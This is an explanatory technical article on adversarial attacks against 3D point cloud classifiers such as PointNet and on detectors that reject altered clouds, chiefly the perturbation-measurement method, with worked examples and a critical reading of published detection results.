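# Detecting and rejecting adversarial 3D point clouds: what a detector gains and loses by relying on the victim network's outputs

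## What is a 3D adversarial point cloud, and what does it mean to detect and reject one?

A 3D point cloud is a set of points, each with x, y and z coordinates, that together trace the surface of an object or scene. Laser scanners (LiDAR) and depth cameras produce point clouds directly, and self-driving cars and robots use neural networks to classify what the points show. An adversarial point cloud is one that somebody has deliberately altered so that a network misclassifies the object, ideally without any change that a person would notice. A detect-and-reject defence puts a detector in front of the network, which labels each input benign or adversarial and rejects those it labels adversarial. The defence doesn't change the network or the inputs it accepts.

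*Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2019) introduced the earliest detector of this sort for point clouds. It randomly perturbs each input many times and measures how much the victim network's outputs vary. The victim network is the one that the attacker wants to fool and the defence protects, so a detector that relies on its outputs is called victim-dependent. *3D-VFD* (Zhu, Zhou et al., 2022) introduced a victim-free detector, also called 3D-VFD, which judges the geometry of the cloud and never runs the victim network.

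### PointNet and its critical points

An image is a grid, and each pixel has a fixed place in it. A point cloud has no such order: a file can list the same thousand points in any sequence, and a classifier should give the same answer every time. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, achieved this with a network of a very simple form, and PointNet has been the usual target of attacks on point clouds ever since. For a cloud X it computes

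f(X) = γ( max over x in X of h(x) )

Here h is a small neural network that turns the coordinates of each point, separately, into a list of K numbers. The max operation (max-pooling) keeps the largest value across all points at each of the K positions. This gives a single feature vector of length K, which a further network, γ, converts into a score for each class. The output of f does not depend on the order of the points, because reordering them does not change the largest value at any position.

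Max-pooling makes the network's output depend on at most K of the cloud's points, which matters a great deal for attacks. Suppose K = 2 and the cloud has three points, with h(a) = (5, 1), h(b) = (2, 4) and h(c) = (3, 3). The pooled vector is (5, 4). Point a supplies the 5 and b supplies the 4, so deleting c doesn't change the output, but deleting a lowers the 5 to a 3. Points such as a and b, which determine the pooled vector, are called critical points. Adding a point with h-values (4, 4) also changes nothing, because it doesn't exceed the pooled vector in either coordinate. Qi and colleagues proved that a cloud gets the same output as the original if it contains all the critical points and none of its other points exceeds the pooled vector in any coordinate.

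They thought this explained why PointNet is so robust to accidental damage. When they removed half of the points at random, accuracy fell by only 3.8 percentage points, but an attacker chooses which points to remove.

Most of the experiments on these defences use ModelNet40, a benchmark of 12,311 computer-aided-design (CAD) models of man-made objects in 40 classes, such as airplanes, chairs and guitars. Its standard split has 9,843 shapes for training and 2,468 for testing. Qi and colleagues sampled 1,024 points evenly from the surface of each model and scaled them into a sphere of radius 1, and 1,024 is still the usual number. PointNet classifies 89.2% of the test shapes correctly. Some of its errors are understandable, because even people struggle to tell certain classes apart, such as chair and stool, as Liu, Yu and Su (2019) noted in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep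 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*. They ran most of their own tests on 16 more distinct classes. The shapes in ModelNet40 are also synthetic and complete, whereas real scans have noise, background and hidden sides, so the benign inputs in these tests are cleaner than those a detector would receive from a real scanner.

### Shifting, adding and dropping

In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for a point cloud close to the original that the network assigns to any wrong class. A targeted attack is harder because the network has to output one particular wrong class. In both cases, the attacker can move, add or remove points.

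To **shift** points, Zhang and colleagues compute the gradient of the true class's score with respect to every coordinate, which gives the direction to move each point to lower the score. They move all the points a small step that way and repeat until the average distance from the altered points to the original cloud reaches a set limit. With a limit of 0.02, PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 fell from 89.2% to 59.2%. It fell to 9.3% at 0.05 and to zero at 0.06.

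Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, **add points** to an object, such as a bottle, and leave the original points unchanged. They start the new points at critical positions, optimise where they go, and discard those that hardly move. The remaining new points lie scattered close to the object's surface. All of their targeted attacks on PointNet with this method succeeded. They also added compact shapes near the object, such as a ball or a miniature airplane. Three shapes were enough in 99.3% of cases, and one was enough in 78.8%.

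**Dropping.** A point is either present or absent, so its removal has no gradient. *PointCloud Saliency Maps* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) approximates removal by moving the point towards the centre of the cloud, where it carries almost no information about the shape. The gradient along that path gives each point a score, and the attack drops the highest-scoring points a few at a time, recomputing the scores as it goes. Dropping 200 of 1,024 points this way cut PointNet's accuracy to 44.3%, compared with 87.7% when 200 points were dropped at random.

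Critical points differ in importance, and membership of the critical set does not measure that difference. This is why the best strategy that Zheng and colleagues could build from the set alone lowered accuracy only to 58.1%, a weaker result than that of their own method. Zhang and colleagues rank critical points by the effect of removing them, which they calculate from the gap between the largest and second-largest value at each position, weighted by that position's effect on the true class's score. In the example above, the gap is 2 for point a and 1 for point b.

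These attacks are old, but they still work against undefended networks. In *APC*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran eleven attacks of all three types against three networks on ModelNet40. Average accuracy under attack was 6.0% for PointNet, 14.6% for DGCNN, which builds graphs of neighbouring points, and 41.4% for PointNet++, a successor of PointNet that works on nested regions of the cloud.

### What the attacker knows

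All the attacks described so far need the network's gradients, and hence its parameters. This is the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, as Naderi and Bajić (2023) define it in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, the attacker can submit inputs and see outputs but knows nothing of the network's structure. They call partial knowledge "gray-box". A black-box attacker can estimate the gradient by submitting many slightly different clouds and comparing the outputs. *NoPain* (2025) describes an earlier attack, 3DHacker, that works from the predicted labels without needing the scores.

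An attacker who has neither the victim's gradients nor its outputs is left with a transfer attack, which means building the adversarial cloud against their own network and hoping it also fools the victim. Zhang and colleagues found that their plain gradient attack transferred badly. Clouds made against PointNet lowered the accuracy of PointNet++ only from 94.6% to 94.2%. When they added momentum, so that each step also carried forward the earlier gradients, the same transfer lowered it from 80.3% to 5.5%. (The starting figures differ because each test used its own selection of shapes.) In *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance*, Pang, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified the 200 most important points for several networks and found that these lay in much the same places, such as the nose, wings and tail of an airplane. This is a plausible reason why transfer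 works, since an attack that damages those regions has a fair chance of fooling a network the attacker has no access to.

### How far is the altered cloud from the original?

An attack has to stay close to the original to be of interest. Anybody can get a chair classified as a car by sending in a car. If the attacker only shifts points, each altered point has a known partner in the original, and the ordinary norms from work on images will do: the largest displacement, for instance, or the Euclidean length of all the displacements together. These norms break down once the two clouds have different numbers of points. Zhang and colleagues therefore use three other measures. With S for the original cloud and S′ for the altered one, they are:

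- Chamfer distance: D_C = (1/|S′|) · Σ over s′ in S′ of (min over s in S of ‖s − s′‖), the average distance from an altered point to the nearest original point.
- Hausdorff distance: D_H = max over s′ in S′ of (min over s in S of ‖s − s′‖), the largest of those distances.
- Count of changed points: ΔN = | |S| − |S′| |, the difference in the number of points.

None of them covers all three attack types.

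| | Shifting | Adding | Dropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamfer | Rises with the average shift, but hardly at all if points slide along the surface | Rises, but unchanged points dilute the average | Always 0 |
| Hausdorff | Reflects only the farthest point | Gives one stray point and a hundred the same value | Always 0 |
| Count | Always 0 | Exact, but ignores where the points are | Exact, but ignores which points are gone |

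The distances for dropping are zero because every surviving point was in the original, so its nearest original point is itself. Two-sided versions, which *Enhanced 3D Shape Analysis via Information Geometry* (2025) sets out, also measure from the original to the altered cloud. The two-sided Chamfer distance still stays small on a densely sampled surface, because a dropped point usually has a surviving neighbour close by. The two-sided Hausdorff distance grows if the missing points lie together and leave a hole.

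Sliding is a real gap in the Chamfer distance. Liu and colleagues built an attack that pushes every shifted point back onto the object's surface, so that the shape stays the same and only the density of points changes. It still fooled PointNet 26% of the time on ModelNet40. *Density-aware Chamfer Distance as a Comprehensive Metric for Point Cloud Completion* (2021) identifies this insensitivity to density as an intrinsic defect of the measure, along with a strong influence of outliers. (Outliers sway the Hausdorff distance even more, which is why Zhang and colleagues preferred Chamfer for noisy sensor data.)

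The simple count, ΔN, also misses some changes. It stays at 0 if an attacker drops ten points and adds ten elsewhere. *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) instead takes the size of the larger cloud minus the number of points that the two clouds share, which gives 10 in this case. However, under this measure, moving all 1,024 points very slightly counts as 1,024 changes.

Budgets from different papers are also hard to compare. Xiang and colleagues square the distances, and Naderi and Bajić sum them where others average. The choice of points to average over also matters. Suppose an attacker adds 32 points, each at a distance of 0.1 from a cloud of 1,024. The average is 0.1 over the added points but about 0.003 over the whole altered cloud. The 2019 detection paper treats these two quantities as equal in its adding attack, which would be correct for sums but not for averages.

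### Rejecting an input

A detector computes a score s(X) for each incoming cloud and compares it with a threshold τ that the defender fixed in advance. If s(X) is above τ, the system discards the cloud without classifying it. Otherwise, it passes the cloud unchanged to the victim network. Zhu and colleagues call this a passive defence and stress its appeal where precision matters, because benign clouds that pass keep every coordinate and the defence requires no retraining.

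The alternatives to detection all intervene more. Purification changes the input before classification to remove the attack, and robust training changes the network, typically by training it on adversarial clouds. Certified defences come with a proof that the predicted label cannot change if the attacker alters no more than a certain number of points. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) gets this guarantee from a majority vote over random subsets of the cloud.

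### Measuring a detector

The false alarm rate is the share of benign inputs that the detector rejects. Both this rate and the share of adversarial inputs caught depend on the detector's threshold, so neither means much without the other. The detection rate at t% is the share of adversarial inputs caught when the threshold is set to reject t% of benign inputs. At t = 5, a detector on ModelNet40 rejects about 123 of the 2,468 benign test shapes.

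AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold τ. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible τ. As *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) explains, the area under it is the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

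Suppose a detector gives four benign clouds scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four adversarial clouds scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. The adversarial cloud scores higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. With this same AUROC, a defender who tolerates no false alarms catches only two of the four attacks, while one who accepts rejecting a single benign cloud catches all four. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) makes the general criticism that AUROC averages over the whole range of false alarm rates, when usually only the low rates matter in practice.

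Detection results also depend on the choice of benign inputs. In their 2019 tests, Zhang and colleagues reported AUROC separately against all benign test shapes and against only those that PointNet classifies correctly. AUROC was higher against the correctly classified shapes, and their detection rates use only that easier set.

These measures cover only detection, not whether the victim network correctly classifies the inputs that the detector accepts. Robust accuracy with detection covers both. It is the complement of the robust risk with detection, which Tramèr (2022) defines in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. It is the share of shapes for which the system accepts and correctly classifies the original, and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within distance ε. Rejecting a clean input counts as an error, so a defence that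 rejects everything scores zero. PointNet's accuracy is 89.2%, so a false alarm rate of 5% could lower the figure to 84.2% before any attack, if all the false alarms fall on shapes that the network would have classified correctly.

This definition is demanding because it covers every cloud within the allowed distance. AUROC and detection rates come from a fixed batch of attacked clouds. Such a batch can give only an upper bound on robust accuracy with detection, because another cloud within the same distance might still be misclassified without being rejected.

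## How can a classifier's own outputs reveal an attack?

A network's scores tend to be less steady for an attacked cloud than for a benign one. Moving every point slightly at random barely changes the scores for an ordinary chair, but it may change them a lot if an attacker has altered the chair so that the network labels it a table. Zhang and colleagues built their detector, perturbation-measurement (PM), on this difference.

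### Why an attacked cloud is less stable

A cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates, so it is one position in a 3,072-dimensional space, which the network divides into regions, one or more per class. The method relies on Zhang and colleagues' assumption that adversarial clouds occupy a narrow and highly structured part of this space. Formally, they assume that only a tiny share of the clouds within a small distance δ of a benign cloud are adversarial.

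There is good support for the claim that random noise rarely turns a benign cloud into an adversarial one. Xiang and colleagues note that PointNet's critical points help it tolerate missing points and random perturbation. Stability under noise also coexists with weakness under attack outside point clouds, and *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) argues that this is typical of a broad class of problems.

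Random noise as large as an attack almost never has the same effect, largely because a point cloud has so many dimensions. Suppose an attack moves each of 1,024 points by 0.02. The total displacement has length 0.02 × √1024 = 0.64, all in one harmful direction. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.02 in every coordinate moves the points farther, by about 0.032 each on average, but spreads that movement over 3,072 dimensions. Its component along the attack's direction has a standard deviation of only 0.02, about 3% of 0.64.

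If noise rarely moves a benign cloud into the wrong class, it should also have trouble moving an adversarial cloud back out, which is a problem for a detector that expects noise to change adversarial labels. Experiments on images support this. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) reports a test that added Gaussian noise to each of 125 adversarial images 100 times at every noise level and counted how many noisy copies kept their label. Clean images were remarkably robust. Adversarial images were less robust, but moving them completely out of the wrong class took considerably stronger noise than the original adversarial distortion. The width of the adversarial regions also depended on the classifier. On handwritten digits, a small perturbation returned more adversarial images to the correct class with a simple logistic model than with a deeper convolutional network.

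PM can work even if the label never returns to the correct class, because it uses the classifier's scores, which can change a good deal while the top class stays the same. Zhang and colleagues observe that small perturbations usually leave the predicted class unchanged, which is one reason they don't simply classify the perturbed copies and accept the result.

The same change in a classifier's raw outputs moves its scores further when the cloud is close to a boundary between classes. A classifier like PointNet uses the softmax function to turn its raw outputs into scores between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. With two classes, a score p changes with the difference between the raw outputs at the rate p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at the boundary, where p = 0.5, but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99. Equal jitter in the raw outputs therefore moves the score about 25 times as far at the boundary as at p = 0.99. The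 score's variance is about 640 times as large, because variance grows with the square of the movement.

For weak Gaussian noise there is a simple general formula. If o_k(X) is the score of class k for the cloud X, then

Var(o_k) ≈ σ² · ‖∇o_k(X)‖²

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and ∇o_k is the gradient of the score with respect to all the coordinates. PM with weak noise is thus roughly a measurement of how steep the scores are around the input. An attack that stops just across the boundary leaves its cloud in a steep place. By the same reasoning, an attack that goes on until the network is confident in the wrong class should be harder to detect.

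### The procedure

PM handles each incoming cloud X in four steps:

1. Make M perturbed copies, X′₁ to X′_M, each with the same kind of perturbation.
2. Run the victim network on every copy and record its scores for all the classes.
3. Reduce the M sets of scores to a single number, such as their variance.
4. Compare that number with a threshold, and reject X if it is on the adversarial side.

The perturbed copies serve only for this test. PM needs no training and adds no second network, and the defender can set the threshold from benign clouds alone. (Choosing a good perturbation is another matter, because that takes examples of attacks.)

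The number of copies, M, affects the detector's accuracy, and each copy requires another run of the victim network. Zhang and colleagues don't give a value of M for the detector, only for their adaptive attack, which averages over 100 copies at each step. If a class score were normally distributed over the copies, an estimate of its variance from M independent copies would have a relative standard error of √(2/(M − 1)), which is 47% with 10 copies and 14% with 100. A small M would make it harder to distinguish benign and adversarial clouds whose true variances are close, but would do little harm where they differ a hundredfold.

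### Three ways to perturb a cloud

**Gaussian noising** adds an independent random number to each coordinate:

X′_i = X + ρ_i, with every entry of ρ_i drawn from N(0, σ²)

Zhang and colleagues used σ from 0.012 to 0.028, for clouds scaled to fit in a sphere of radius 1. Against their shifting attack with a Chamfer distance of 0.02, they set σ to 0.020. As calculated above, noise that strong moves a point about 0.032 on average, so the detector disturbs the cloud more than the attacker did.

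**Quantisation** rounds each coordinate down to a multiple of a step size:

X′_i = ⌊X / q_i⌋ · q_i, with q_i = μ · i / M

The step grows from μ/M for the first copy to μ for the last. With μ = 0.08, a coordinate of 0.137 becomes 0.13 at a step of 0.01, 0.12 at a step of 0.04 and 0.08 at the full step. Adversarial shifts are small, so coarse rounding is meant to remove many of them while keeping the overall shape. Unlike the other two perturbations, this one is deterministic, and the copies differ only because their steps differ. Because the formula always rounds down, a coarse step also moves the whole cloud, by about 0.04 along each axis at a step of 0.08.

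**Random sampling** keeps n of the cloud's N points, chosen at random without replacement. Zhang and colleagues used n = 500, 950 or 1,000, depending on the attack. Their formula doesn't match their description. It keeps each point with probability 1/2, so the number of points kept would vary from run to run and average about half of the cloud. Settings such as n = 1,000 make sense only if that number is fixed.

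### Three statistics

Write o′_ik for the score of class k on the i-th copy, and N_c for the number of classes. Set-Indiv Variance (SIV) takes the variance of each class's score over the copies and averages these variances over the classes:

SIV = (1/N_c) · Σ over k of Var over i (o′_ik)

The other two statistics use only the highest score on each copy, m_i = max over k of o′_ik, which is the network's confidence in its top-ranked class. Zhang and colleagues took the idea from work on out-of-distribution detection, where low confidence is a sign that an input is unlike the training data.

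- Confidence Average (CoA) = (1/M) · Σ over i of m_i
- Confidence Variance (CoV) = Var over i (m_i)

High values of SIV and CoV point to an attack, as do low values of CoA.

A small example shows how the statistics differ. Suppose there are three classes and four copies, and the victim network produces these scores:

| Copy | Benign cloud | Adversarial cloud |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 |
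| 2 | 0.93, 0.04, 0.03 | 0.20, 0.75, 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.55, 0.40, 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.94, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.15, 0.80, 0.05 |

For the benign cloud, the first class has a mean score of 0.945. The four scores differ from it by 0.005, −0.015, 0.015 and −0.005, so their variance (the mean of the squared differences) is 0.000125. The variances for the second and third classes are about 0.000069 and 0.000019. Averaging the three gives an SIV of about 0.00007.

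For the adversarial cloud, the first class has a mean of 0.40, with differences from the mean of 0.30, −0.20, 0.15 and −0.25, which give a variance of 0.05375. The second class rises by as much as the first falls, so it has the same variance. The third class never changes, so its variance is 0. The SIV is (0.05375 + 0.05375 + 0) / 3, or about 0.036, which is about 500 times the benign value. Any threshold between the two values would separate these clouds.

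CoA also separates them, with an average top score of 0.945 for the benign cloud and 0.70 for the adversarial one. Their CoVs are 0.000125 and 0.00875, a ratio of only 70. CoV is less sensitive because it ignores which class has the top score. Between the first and second copies of the adversarial cloud, the top score rises only from 0.70 to 0.75, although the network has switched classes. If a cloud's copies alternated between 0.95 for one class and 0.95 for another, its CoV would be zero and its CoA would be high, like a benign cloud's, but its SIV would be large.

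Zhang and colleagues chose variance over entropy, another common measure of uncertainty, because variance separated adversarial and benign clouds better in practice. They give no theoretical argument for SIV, but they offer proofs for the other two statistics, covering CoA where the network's score is locally concave and CoV where it is locally convex. The proofs simplify the problem to two classes and a single dimension. In the proof for CoV, the score is steeper around the adversarial input, so it varies more over an interval of the same width. Zhang and colleagues conclude from these results that confidence can always be used to distinguish an adversarial input from a benign one, but the statistics of the two groups overlap in their own experiments, which contradicts this. The proofs' assumptions must therefore fail for at least some real clouds, and the case for PM rests on the experiments.

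### What PM detects

Zhang and colleagues tested PM with PointNet as the victim network, on the test shapes of ModelNet40. They used three untargeted attacks of their own:

- The pointwise-gradient attack is the gradient-guided shifting attack described earlier.
- The point-detach attack drops critical points one by one, using the ranking described earlier and updating it each time.
- The point-attach attack adds points at random positions and then moves only those points to lower the true class's score, with a penalty for straying from the surface.

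They count a cloud as adversarial only if the network classified the original correctly and misclassifies the altered version. The table gives the best combination of perturbation and statistic they found for each attack, and the statistic was always SIV.

| Attack | Best perturbation | AUROC | Detection rate at 5% | Detection rate at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting, Chamfer distance 0.02 | Quantisation, μ = 0.08 | 0.938 | 61.34% | 80.78% |
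| Dropping 20 points | Gaussian noising, σ = 0.012 | 0.952 | 65.69% | 88.73% |
| Dropping 40 points | Gaussian noising, σ = 0.012 | 0.934 | 54.26% | 77.56% |
| Adding 32 points | Random sampling, n = 1,000 | 0.982 | 93.15% | 95.21% |

The AUROC here, like the detection rates, is against correctly classified benign shapes only. Including the others lowers it by 0.01 to 0.03.

PM does much better than chance. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a detector that guessed would catch 5% of attacks, while PM catches at least 50%. Zhang and colleagues report that PM detects more than 75% of adversarial clouds, but for shifting and dropping attacks that is true only at a false alarm rate of 10%. At that rate, the system would reject about 220 of the roughly 2,200 test shapes that PointNet classifies correctly. At 5%, between a third and nearly half of the shifting and dropping attacks go undetected.

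The result for added points is by far the best, although it comes from the smallest set of attacks. Adding 32 points lowered PointNet's accuracy by only about five percentage points, so roughly 130 clouds fooled the network. With so few, a difference of two percentage points in the detection rate amounts to two or three clouds.

### Stronger attacks

Shifting and dropping attacks became harder to detect as they grew stronger. When Zhang and colleagues raised the Chamfer distance of the shifting attack from 0.02 to 0.05, a level that fools PointNet on far more shapes, PM's best AUROC fell from 0.938 to 0.859. The detection rates in the table come from the milder attack. Testing at that level is reasonable because some clouds above 0.02 are distorted enough that a person might notice. But nobody may be looking at the clouds that a robot or a car receives, so a detector that works without human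 help must also catch visible attacks.

Dropping points showed the same trend on a smaller scale, with AUROC falling from 0.952 for 20 dropped points to 0.934 for 40. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the outputs fluctuating less once the critical points are gone. This fits the account of steepness above, in which a cloud well inside the wrong class has flat scores and looks as steady as a benign one.

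The stronger shifting attack lowered CoA's score the most. With quantisation, CoA fell from 0.913 to 0.809, while SIV fell from 0.938 to 0.859. The stronger attack may have made PointNet more confident in its wrong answers, which would affect CoA most because it relies only on the level of confidence.

### Why random sampling suits added points

Point-attach leaves every original point in the cloud, so removing the added points would undo the attack exactly. Of the three perturbations, only random sampling can remove them. Gaussian noise and rounding move an added point slightly, so its features may still exceed those of the original points at the same positions in the pooled vector.

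Adding 32 points to a cloud of 1,024 gives 1,056. Each copy keeps 1,000 of these and discards 56, of which an average of 1.7 are the attacker's. About 83% of copies lose at least one of the attacker's points. Because the attacker optimised the 32 points together, losing even one or two can shift the scores. If a lost point supplied the largest value at some position of the pooled vector, the second-largest value replaces it, and that value often comes from the original object. Different copies lose different points, so the scores vary from copy to copy. The scores for a benign cloud hardly change, since PointNet tolerates the random removal of far more than 56 points.

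Part of the effect may come from the difference in point counts. If the benign clouds had their usual 1,024 points, sampling 1,000 removed 24 points from each of them and 56 from each attacked cloud. This stronger perturbation would raise the attacked clouds' SIV even if the added points were harmless. Zhu and colleagues guarded against a similar problem in their own experiments by resampling each benign cloud to the same number of points as its attacked counterpart. However, the difference in point counts probably explains only a little of PM's result. With 16 added points, sampling removed 40 points from each attacked cloud, much closer to 24, and the AUROC was still 0.975.

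The imbalance reverses for dropping attacks. With n = 950, sampling removes 74 points from a benign cloud but only 34 from a cloud already missing 40, so the attacked cloud looks steadier than it should. This may be one reason random sampling did worst against dropping attacks.

### One setting for every attack

The results above use a different perturbation for each type of attack, and a defender doesn't know which type is coming. Zhu and colleagues, who later ran PM as a baseline for their own detector, count four parameters that determine its performance and note that their values change with the type of attack. The full results from Zhang and colleagues give some idea of the price of choosing wrongly. These are the AUROC values for SIV with each perturbation:

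| Attack | Random sampling | Quantisation | Gaussian noising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting, 0.02 | 0.913 | 0.938 | 0.921 |
| Shifting, 0.05 | 0.847 | 0.859 | 0.827 |
| Dropping 20 | 0.939 | 0.945 | 0.952 |
| Dropping 40 | 0.913 | 0.925 | 0.934 |
| Adding 16 | 0.975 | 0.847 | 0.858 |
| Adding 32 | 0.982 | 0.875 | 0.889 |

The choice of perturbation matters a lot against attacks that add points, but little against attacks that shift or drop them. With 16 points added, quantisation falls short of random sampling by 0.13 and Gaussian noising by 0.12. Random sampling is never more than 0.025 behind the best perturbation, so it looks like the safest choice for a defender who can use only one.

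Even this comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the strength of each perturbation also varied with the type of attack. Random sampling kept 500 points against shifting, 950 against dropping and 1,000 against adding. Gaussian noise had a σ of 0.020 or 0.028 against shifting and 0.012 against the other two. Zhang and colleagues did not publish results for one fixed strength against all three types of attack, so the performance of a fixed version of PM is unknown. They also describe no separate set of shapes for choosing the settings. If they picked the best combinations using the same clouds they report results on, the figures are somewhat optimistic for that reason too.

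A defender could instead run all three perturbations and reject any cloud that fails any of the tests. If each test had a 5% false alarm rate, the combined rate could be as high as 15%, which would happen if the three tests rejected different benign clouds. To guarantee a combined rate of at most 5%, the defender would have to hold each test to about 1.7%, and each would then catch fewer attacks. Running all three tests would also require the victim network to classify three times as many copies of every input.

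## What does a detector need from the victim network, and what weaknesses does it inherit?

PM needs the victim network's scores for many perturbed copies of every input. A company that runs its own network can easily supply these scores, but a customer who sends point clouds to someone else's network over the internet may get back only a label, such as "chair", and then cannot use PM. Some other victim-dependent detectors need only predicted labels, while others need more access than PM because they use the network's internal features.

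### Detection from labels alone

Under perturbations as mild as PM's, the predicted label usually stays the same on every copy, so it is weak evidence of whether a cloud is adversarial. A detector can get more information from labels by strengthening the perturbation in steps and recording when the label changes. *PointCRT* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this principle on point clouds, but to detect backdoor attacks rather than adversarial clouds.

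*Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a backdoor attack as one in which the attacker inserts a trigger into a small portion of the training data. The trained network then assigns any input with the trigger to a class the attacker chose, but classifies benign inputs normally. The trigger can be, for instance, a small ball of extra points or a 10° rotation of the object. An adversarial attack exploits weaknesses the trained network already has, without changing the training data.

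PointCRT follows an earlier method for images, TeCo, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, designed for cloud services and devices that return only labels. TeCo works as follows:

1. Record the network's label for the original image.
2. Apply one type of corruption, such as Gaussian noise, at severity 1, then 2, and so on up to 5. Record the first severity at which the label changes, or 6 if it never does.
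3. Repeat this for 15 types of corruption.
4. Take the standard deviation of the 15 recorded severities, and reject the image if it is above a threshold.

Liu and colleagues found that in networks with a backdoor, images with a trigger withstood some corruptions very well and others very badly, while clean images withstood most corruptions about equally. For example, if there were only four types of corruption, the predicted label of a clean image might change at severities 3, 3, 4 and 3, which have a standard deviation of 0.4. The label of an image with a trigger might change at 6, 1, 5 and 2, with a standard deviation of 2.1.

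Hu and colleagues found that such image detectors did not work on point clouds. PointCRT therefore keeps the whole list of severities and passes it to a trained nonlinear classifier. *PointCRT* reports an average AUROC above 0.934. When Feng and colleagues tested the method on other attacks, its AUROC was 0.975 for the ball of extra points but only 0.778 for the rotation.

These figures are weak evidence about adversarial clouds. Liu and colleagues suspect that the unevenness comes from training the network for two goals, classifying normally and responding to the trigger. A network trained on clean data is not trained for the second goal. An adversarial cloud close to a class boundary would probably change label at a low severity under almost every corruption, instead of at uneven severities. A label-only detector for adversarial clouds might therefore flag clouds with low severities, but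 this is an inference, and the detector would also tend to flag benign clouds near a boundary.

### Scores and internal features

PM needs more than labels. Its SIV statistic requires the score of every class, while CoV, the variance of the highest score, requires only the highest score for each copy. Some services return just that score along with the label. CoV performed almost as well as SIV in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Against their shifting attack with a Chamfer distance of 0.05, its AUROC was at most 0.01 lower with each of the three perturbations.

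*Self-Robust 3D Point Recognition via Gather-Vector Guidance* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced GvG-PointNet++, which uses features from inside the network. PointNet++ computes a feature vector for each local region of a cloud and combines these vectors to classify the object. Dong and colleagues reasoned that a clean region's position on the object, such as the upper part of a bottle, should be predictable from its features. A small attack hardly moves the centre of the whole cloud, but it may distort a region's features enough to make the predicted position wrong.

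The network therefore predicts a gather vector for each region, which should point from the region to the centre of the object. Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, give the rule as

c_i = x_i + v_i, and keep feature f_i only if ‖c_i − c_g‖ < r

Here x_i is the centre of region i, v_i is the gather vector that the network predicts from f_i, and c_g is the true centre of the cloud. The sum c_i is the region's estimate of the object's centre. If this estimate is at least r away from c_g, the network masks the feature f_i, setting it to zero before the final classification. Sun and colleagues used r = 0.08.

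For example, a region might be centred at (0.6, 0, 0) on an object centred at the origin. A gather vector of (−0.55, 0.03, 0) puts the object's centre at (0.05, 0.03, 0), an error of 0.06, so the network keeps the feature. A gather vector of (−0.4, 0.1, 0) gives an error of 0.22, so the network discards it.

The network has to learn these vectors during training, so the training loss has a second term:

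L = L_class + λ · Σ over i of ‖c_i − c_g‖₁

L_class is the usual classification loss, and λ weights the errors in the predicted centres. A defender can add PM to a finished network, but not this mechanism.

GvG-PointNet++ discards some features and classifies every cloud with the rest, so it is not a detect-and-reject defence, even though Sun and colleagues discuss it as a form of detection. In tests by Dong and colleagues, it lowered the success rate of an iterative gradient attack from 94.37% to 75.69%. Sun and colleagues later defeated it with attacks that also target the gather vectors. A defender could instead reject any cloud that loses too many features, but the false alarm rate of such a rule is unknown.

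| | Needs from the network | Threat | Response | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCRT | Predicted labels | Backdoor triggers | Rejects the input | Train a separate classifier |
| PM | Class scores | Adversarial clouds | Rejects the input | Choose a perturbation and a threshold |
| GvG-PointNet++ | Local features | Adversarial clouds | Discards features and classifies the rest | Train the network with an extra loss |

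### PM's two kinds of error

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error in PM. The first comes from the method, because the SIV values of benign and adversarial clouds overlap and any threshold misses some attacks or rejects some benign clouds. They suggest that better perturbations and statistics could reduce the overlap. The second comes from the victim network, because PM is more likely to mistake a benign cloud for an attack if the network misclassifies it.

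The second error shows in the gap between their AUROC against all benign clouds and against only the correctly classified ones. The gap looks small, but misclassified clouds make up only 10.8% of the benign set. AUROC averages over benign clouds, so the figure for the whole set is a weighted average of the figures for its two parts:

AUROC_all = 0.892 · AUROC_correct + 0.108 · AUROC_misclassified

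Solving for the last term gives the final column of this table, which Zhang and colleagues did not report.

| Attack | All benign | Correctly classified benign | Misclassified benign (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting, 0.02 | 0.9168 | 0.9381 | 0.74 |
| Dropping 20 | 0.9229 | 0.9517 | 0.69 |
| Dropping 40 | 0.9011 | 0.9343 | 0.63 |
| Adding 32 | 0.9729 | 0.9816 | 0.90 |

PM is thus much worse at telling attacks from the network's ordinary mistakes. With 40 points dropped, an adversarial cloud has a higher SIV than a misclassified benign cloud only 63% of the time, not far above chance. Still, the overlap between adversarial and correctly classified benign clouds is the larger problem overall. For the shifting attack, AUROC is 0.917 against all benign clouds and 0.938 against the correctly classified ones, so about three quarters of the shortfall from 1 remains when misclassified clouds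 are excluded.

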